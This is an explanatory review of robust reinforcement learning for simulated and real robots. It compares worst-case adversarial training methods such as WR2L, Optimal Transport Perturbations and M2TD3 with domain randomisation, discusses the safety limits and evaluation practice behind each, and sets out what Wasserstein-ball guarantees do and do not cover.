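For each group of test models, the tester should report the mean return, a low quantile and the worst case. Suppose a policy earns 1,000 on 97 of 100 models and 100 on the other three. The mean is 973 and the 5th percentile is 1,000, so only the worst case shows the failures. But the worst case is also the noisiest. If 1,000 models all have a true return of 3,000, and each estimate has a standard error of 100, the lowest estimate will be about 2,680 by chance. Retesting the policy on the worst few models with new random numbers removes most of this bias.

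Training is random too, so the tester should repeat the whole training run with several random seeds. In the RRLS experiments, the method with the best worst-case results on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, had an average worst case of 2,214 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 1,330. A single run could easily have given 900 or 3,500.

Competing methods should use the same underlying learning algorithm and the same total amount of simulation, including the adversary's simulation. Otherwise a better learning algorithm can look like better robustness.

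### WR2L's experiments in 2019

Abdullah and colleagues tested WR2L on four machines in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the cart and pole, Walker, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. For each test model, they averaged the undiscounted return over 20 runs of at most 1,000 steps.

The first tests changed one setting at a time. On the cart, the pole length varied from 0.3 to 3, a range chosen to include models outside the Wasserstein ball. WR2L had higher average returns than the ordinary methods TRPO and PPO and the robust methods RARL and PR-MDP. WR2L can only have improved on TRPO and PPO in part of the range, because both already kept a return of 1,000 over many pole lengths.

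On Hopper and Walker, the policies were trained at a torso density of 1,750 and then tested at other densities, ranging from 500 to 3,000 for Walker. WR2L again did best overall, though it lost some performance in becoming more robust. On Hopper, WR2L also did better than a version of PPO trained at a density of 3,000, which was included to test whether training on one heavier robot would have been enough.

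The next experiments varied torso density and ground friction together on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. Giving the adversary a larger budget produced policies that worked over a wider range of conditions. On Hopper, a budget of 0.015 widened the range compared with a smaller one, and on HalfCheetah, 0.03 did better than 0.005. This is good evidence that raising the budget makes the policy more robust, as intended. In these experiments WR2L updates its policy with PPO, so with a budget of zero it is simply PPO, and comparing the two also isolates the effect of the adversary.

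The largest test used 1,000 robots with every setting altered. Hopper has 11 settings, which are the densities of its four links, the damping and motor inertia of its three joints, and the friction of the ground. HalfCheetah has 21 settings of the same kinds.

| Training | Hopper, 11 settings changed | HalfCheetah, 21 settings changed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Most returns around 1,000 | Returns spread almost evenly |
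| WR2L, adversary controls torso density and friction | Most around 3,000 | Most around 4,500 |
| WR2L, adversary controls every setting | Most around 3,000, somewhat better overall | Most around 4,500, somewhat better overall |

WR2L improves greatly on PPO, but most of the improvement appeared when the adversary controlled only two settings. This weakens the argument for WR2L's more elaborate search. Abdullah and colleagues argue that following a gradient is more efficient than drawing random models when many settings can change. If two settings provide most of the benefit, domain randomisation over those two might have done about as well, and it would have been easy to run.

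Abdullah and colleagues didn't compare WR2L with any method that draws random models. The obvious candidate was EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2017, but Abdullah and colleagues couldn't find its code and didn't write their own version. By their account, EPOpt draws a set of models at random, runs the policy on each and trains only on the worst fraction of the runs. It can also use data from the real system to update the distribution it draws from.

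The missing comparison could favor either gradient search or random sampling. Suppose a robot falls only when five settings are all in the worst fifth of their ranges. A random draw has a 0.2⁵ chance of producing this combination, or about one in 3,100, so a batch of 100 models would include it only about 3% of the time. Gradient search can move all five settings toward it at once if the return declines along the way. If the return stays flat until the robot falls, the gradient gives no direction, while random draws still have some chance of finding the fall.

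The experiments leave other questions open as well:

- RARL and PR-MDP appear only in the tests with one changed setting. The published graphs for two settings and for all settings compare WR2L with PPO alone.
- The results for the 1,000 robots describe where most returns fall, with no figure for the worst robot or the worst 5%. WR2L maximises the worst-case return, so this is the number that matters most.
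- Abdullah and colleagues don't give the number of training seeds. They stopped training when the policy's randomness fell below a threshold, so WR2L and PPO may have used different amounts of simulation.
- There was no hardware trial. They planned one as future work.

### Safety limits on changed robots

Queeney and colleagues tested Optimal Transport Perturbations, the method that trains a network to shift next states, on tasks with safety rules. A simulated cart had to swing up a pole while keeping its position within a limit. A two-legged walker and a four-legged robot each had to walk or run, with limits on the speed of the walker's joints and the angles of the four-legged robot's joints. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the policy could break a safety rule on at most 100 of them, on average.

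Each method trained on the reference model for a million steps with five seeds. Domain randomisation also trained on changed models. The policies were tested with pole lengths from 0.75 to 1.25 (reference 1), walker torso lengths from 0.1 to 0.5 (reference 0.3) and torso densities for the four-legged model from 500 to 1,500 (reference 1,000). The perturbation network changed each coordinate's movement by 2% on average. In the table below, rewards and costs are relative to standard safe training, and a cost is the number of steps that break a rule.

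| Method | Cases within the safety limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal Transport Perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Action adversary (PR-MDP), 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Action adversary (PR-MDP), 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Domain randomisation, correct parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
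| Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |

Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty, an earlier method by Queeney and Benosman, also changes next states. It draws the changes at random and gives more weight to the bad ones, which is less cautious than planning for the worst case.

Compared with standard training, the perturbation network kept far more policies within the limit and earned slightly more reward. In most tasks it lost some reward on the reference model but gained more than that on the changed models. Its safety rate was significantly higher than that of every other method except the stronger action adversary, which was equally safe but earned less reward and caused the most violations during training.

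Queeney and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different safety algorithm. The algorithm in the main test switches between raising the reward and reducing violations, depending on whether the policy currently meets the limit. The second algorithm subtracts a penalty for violations and slowly adjusts its size. With this algorithm, the safety rate rose from 62% to 92% and the cost fell from 0.83 to 0.25, so the benefit doesn't depend on one choice of algorithm.

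Each test changed only one physical setting, so the results don't show how the policies perform when several change together. All the methods used the same training limit of 100 violations. It would have been useful to include standard training with a limit of 50, a simpler form of caution that needs no adversary and would have left some margin for changes in the robot.

### Worst-case training or domain randomisation?

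In the table above, domain randomisation earned the most reward but had more than twice the safety cost of the perturbation network. This fits the two methods' objectives, because a policy that meets the safety limit on average over many robots may still break it on some of them.

The comparison slightly disadvantaged domain randomisation, though. Queeney and colleagues trained it on only the middle half of the test range, such as pole lengths from 0.875 to 1.125. In the two running tasks, the resulting policies often broke the limit on robots outside this range. A designer who knew the full range could have trained on all of it, which might have narrowed the gap.

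Knowing which setting will change matters even more. When domain randomisation varied pole mass or ground friction but the test changed a length or a density, it met the limit in 55% of cases, barely more than standard training, and on the cart it did worse. The strongest argument for the perturbation network in these results is that it used no information about which setting would change.

In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues compared methods on tests that changed three physical settings at once, and they trained domain randomisation on the same ranges as the test. All methods used the learning algorithm TD3, five million steps and ten seeds. The best worst-case method was M2TD3, which Tanabe and colleagues published in 2022. Its adversary chooses physical settings, as in WR2L, but from a fixed range for each setting instead of a Wasserstein ball. M2TD3's critic takes the settings as an input,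 so the adversary can follow the critic's gradient towards harmful ones.

| Robot | Worst case: TD3 | Worst case: domain randomisation | Worst case: M2TD3 | Average: TD3 | Average: domain randomisation | Average: M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 | 20 | 2,323 | 2,600 | 7,501 | 5,577 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 | 2,211 | 2,032 | 2,351 | 6,170 | 4,001 |
| Hopper | 69 | 245 | 274 | 733 | 1,688 | 1,193 |
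| Humanoid standing up | 64,577 | 64,887 | 71,901 | 100,533 | 110,940 | 109,598 |
| Walker | 114 | 1,318 | 2,214 | 2,965 | 4,611 | 4,311 |

M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return on four of the five robots, and domain randomisation had the higher average return on all five. But results varied so much between seeds that many of these gaps could be due to chance. M2TD3's worst-case lead is clearly larger than the noise only on Ant, a four-legged robot. On Walker the lead is a little under two standard errors, and on Hopper and the humanoid it is well under one. Domain randomisation's lead in average return is clear on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

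The right choice therefore depends on the robot. On Ant, M2TD3 loses about 1,900 points of average return but raises the worst case by 2,300, which is worthwhile if a failure would be expensive. On HalfCheetah, it lowers average return by about 2,200 points without improving the worst case. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah's body is so well balanced that changes in mass and friction rarely cause serious trouble, which leaves little for a cautious policy to prevent.

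Other kinds of adversary did worse. On a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, RARL scored 0.33 in the worst case and −0.30 on average, while NR-MDP scored −0.58 on both. Domain randomisation scored 0.52 in the worst case and 1.68 on average. RARL therefore usually gave a worse average than ordinary training and a smaller worst-case improvement than domain randomisation. In Queeney and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an action adversary was among the safest methods, but that adversary trained specifically to cause safety violations, and the test changed only one setting.

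A test should include the reference model, as the benchmark's Hopper task shows. According to the published ranges, Hopper's torso mass varies from 0.1 to 3, but its reference value is 3.53. The benchmark therefore never tests the ordinary TD3 policy on the robot it trained on, and the results don't show how much return the robust methods lose on that robot.

These experiments support worst-case training when failures are serious and the engineer doesn't know what will change. If the engineer knows the likely range and cares about average performance, domain randomisation is better and much simpler. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that the range shouldn't be too wide, because a policy that has to work on very different robots may be slow and imprecise even on the normal one. It recommends first measuring the robot as accurately as practical,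 then randomising only what remains uncertain, with realistic dependencies between settings.

### Newer comparisons and real robots

The RRLS experiments include no method with a Wasserstein limit, so they can't show whether a Wasserstein ball is better than a simple range for each setting. A fair test would give both adversaries the same simulator, the same learning algorithm and sets of comparable size. It would also include EPOpt or domain randomisation, to settle the question WR2L's experiments left open.

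A newer library, *RobustRLlib* (2026), would make this kind of comparison easier. It implements RARL and domain randomisation, each with two learning algorithms, along with several other methods. Its version of Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty uses PPO, while the original used a different type of algorithm, so their scores may differ.

The library also contains SPiDR, a 2026 method that adds a safety penalty to domain randomisation. It trains on random models, and the penalty grows as those models disagree more about the next state. For example, the penalty is small when all the models predict nearly the same landing spot for a foot, and large when some predict a slip. This addresses the weakness that Queeney and colleagues found in domain randomisation, without a worst-case search.

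Kim and Sreenath report that RAPO, which uses KL divergence to limit its adversary, outperforms other robust methods, including on dynamics outside the training distribution. Huang and colleagues have not yet tested their method experimentally. The newest results therefore don't show that using the Wasserstein distance produces better robot controllers than the alternatives.

Neither WR2L nor Optimal Transport Perturbations has hardware results from its creators, but domain randomisation has been used on real machines. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) cites successful transfers from simulation to a four-legged robot, better performance on a robotic arm, and applications to driving and indoor drones.

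*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance for a different purpose, to make the simulator more accurate. The method trains a correction to the simulated motors that reduces the Wasserstein distance between readings from the real robot's own sensors and readings from the simulator. On a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, a policy trained in the uncorrected simulator drifted forwards when commanded to walk sideways. Training with the corrected simulator improved performance on the real robot. The correction also worked at higher walking speeds than those in the recorded data.

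This approach reduces the error that a robust policy would otherwise have to tolerate. It can be combined with robust training, since a more accurate simulator allows a smaller Wasserstein ball and a less cautious policy.

Another option is to keep learning on the real machine. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), As, Tirumala and colleagues carried out more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot and found that standard algorithms can learn reliably, although some common default settings are harmful. A policy that adapts to its own robot doesn't have to compromise between many possible robots. But it has to avoid damaging the robot while it learns, so a robust policy would be a natural starting point.

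### What a guarantee over the ball covers

If the real dynamics lie in the ball, the policy's expected return on the real machine is guaranteed to be at least its worst-case return over the ball. The condition, the expected return and the worst case each need qualification.

Training cannot verify that the ball contains the machine's true dynamics, so this remains an assumption. Huang and colleagues describe the radius as a parameter of the model, not a claim that the ball contains those dynamics. They also distinguish the protection a designer adds on purpose from the error in estimating the reference. If a designer sets the radius to 0.1 for protection, but the estimate of the reference is already off by 0.08 in the same distance, only 0.02 is left for changes in the machine itself.

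Some machines don't fit the framework. If a motor carries out each command one step late, the next state depends on the previous action, so no rule P(s'|s,a) describes the machine, and it makes little sense to ask whether it lies in the Wasserstein ball. Adding the previous action to the state fixes this example, but hidden effects such as a warming motor or a loosening belt are harder to include in the state.

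The guarantee also concerns an average over runs. If the highest possible return is 1,000, an expected return of 900 allows one run in ten to earn nothing. The safety limit of Queeney and colleagues is an average too. A policy that breaks the rule at every step of one run in ten, and never in the others, averages exactly 100 violations per run, which meets the limit. Queeney and colleagues point out that tasks where the robot must never enter certain states need additional methods from control theory.

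Finally, the bound applies to the true worst case, which WR2L and Optimal Transport Perturbations only estimate. The theorem gives a reason to expect their training to help, but tests are needed to show whether it did.

If a policy's return on the real machine is above the computed worst case, that doesn't confirm the guarantee, because the real machine's dynamics are rarely the worst in the Wasserstein ball. A badly trained policy may therefore pass this test.

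Showing with 95% confidence that a real robot falls in fewer than 1% of runs takes about 300 runs without a fall, and the result holds only for the floors, loads and temperatures tested.
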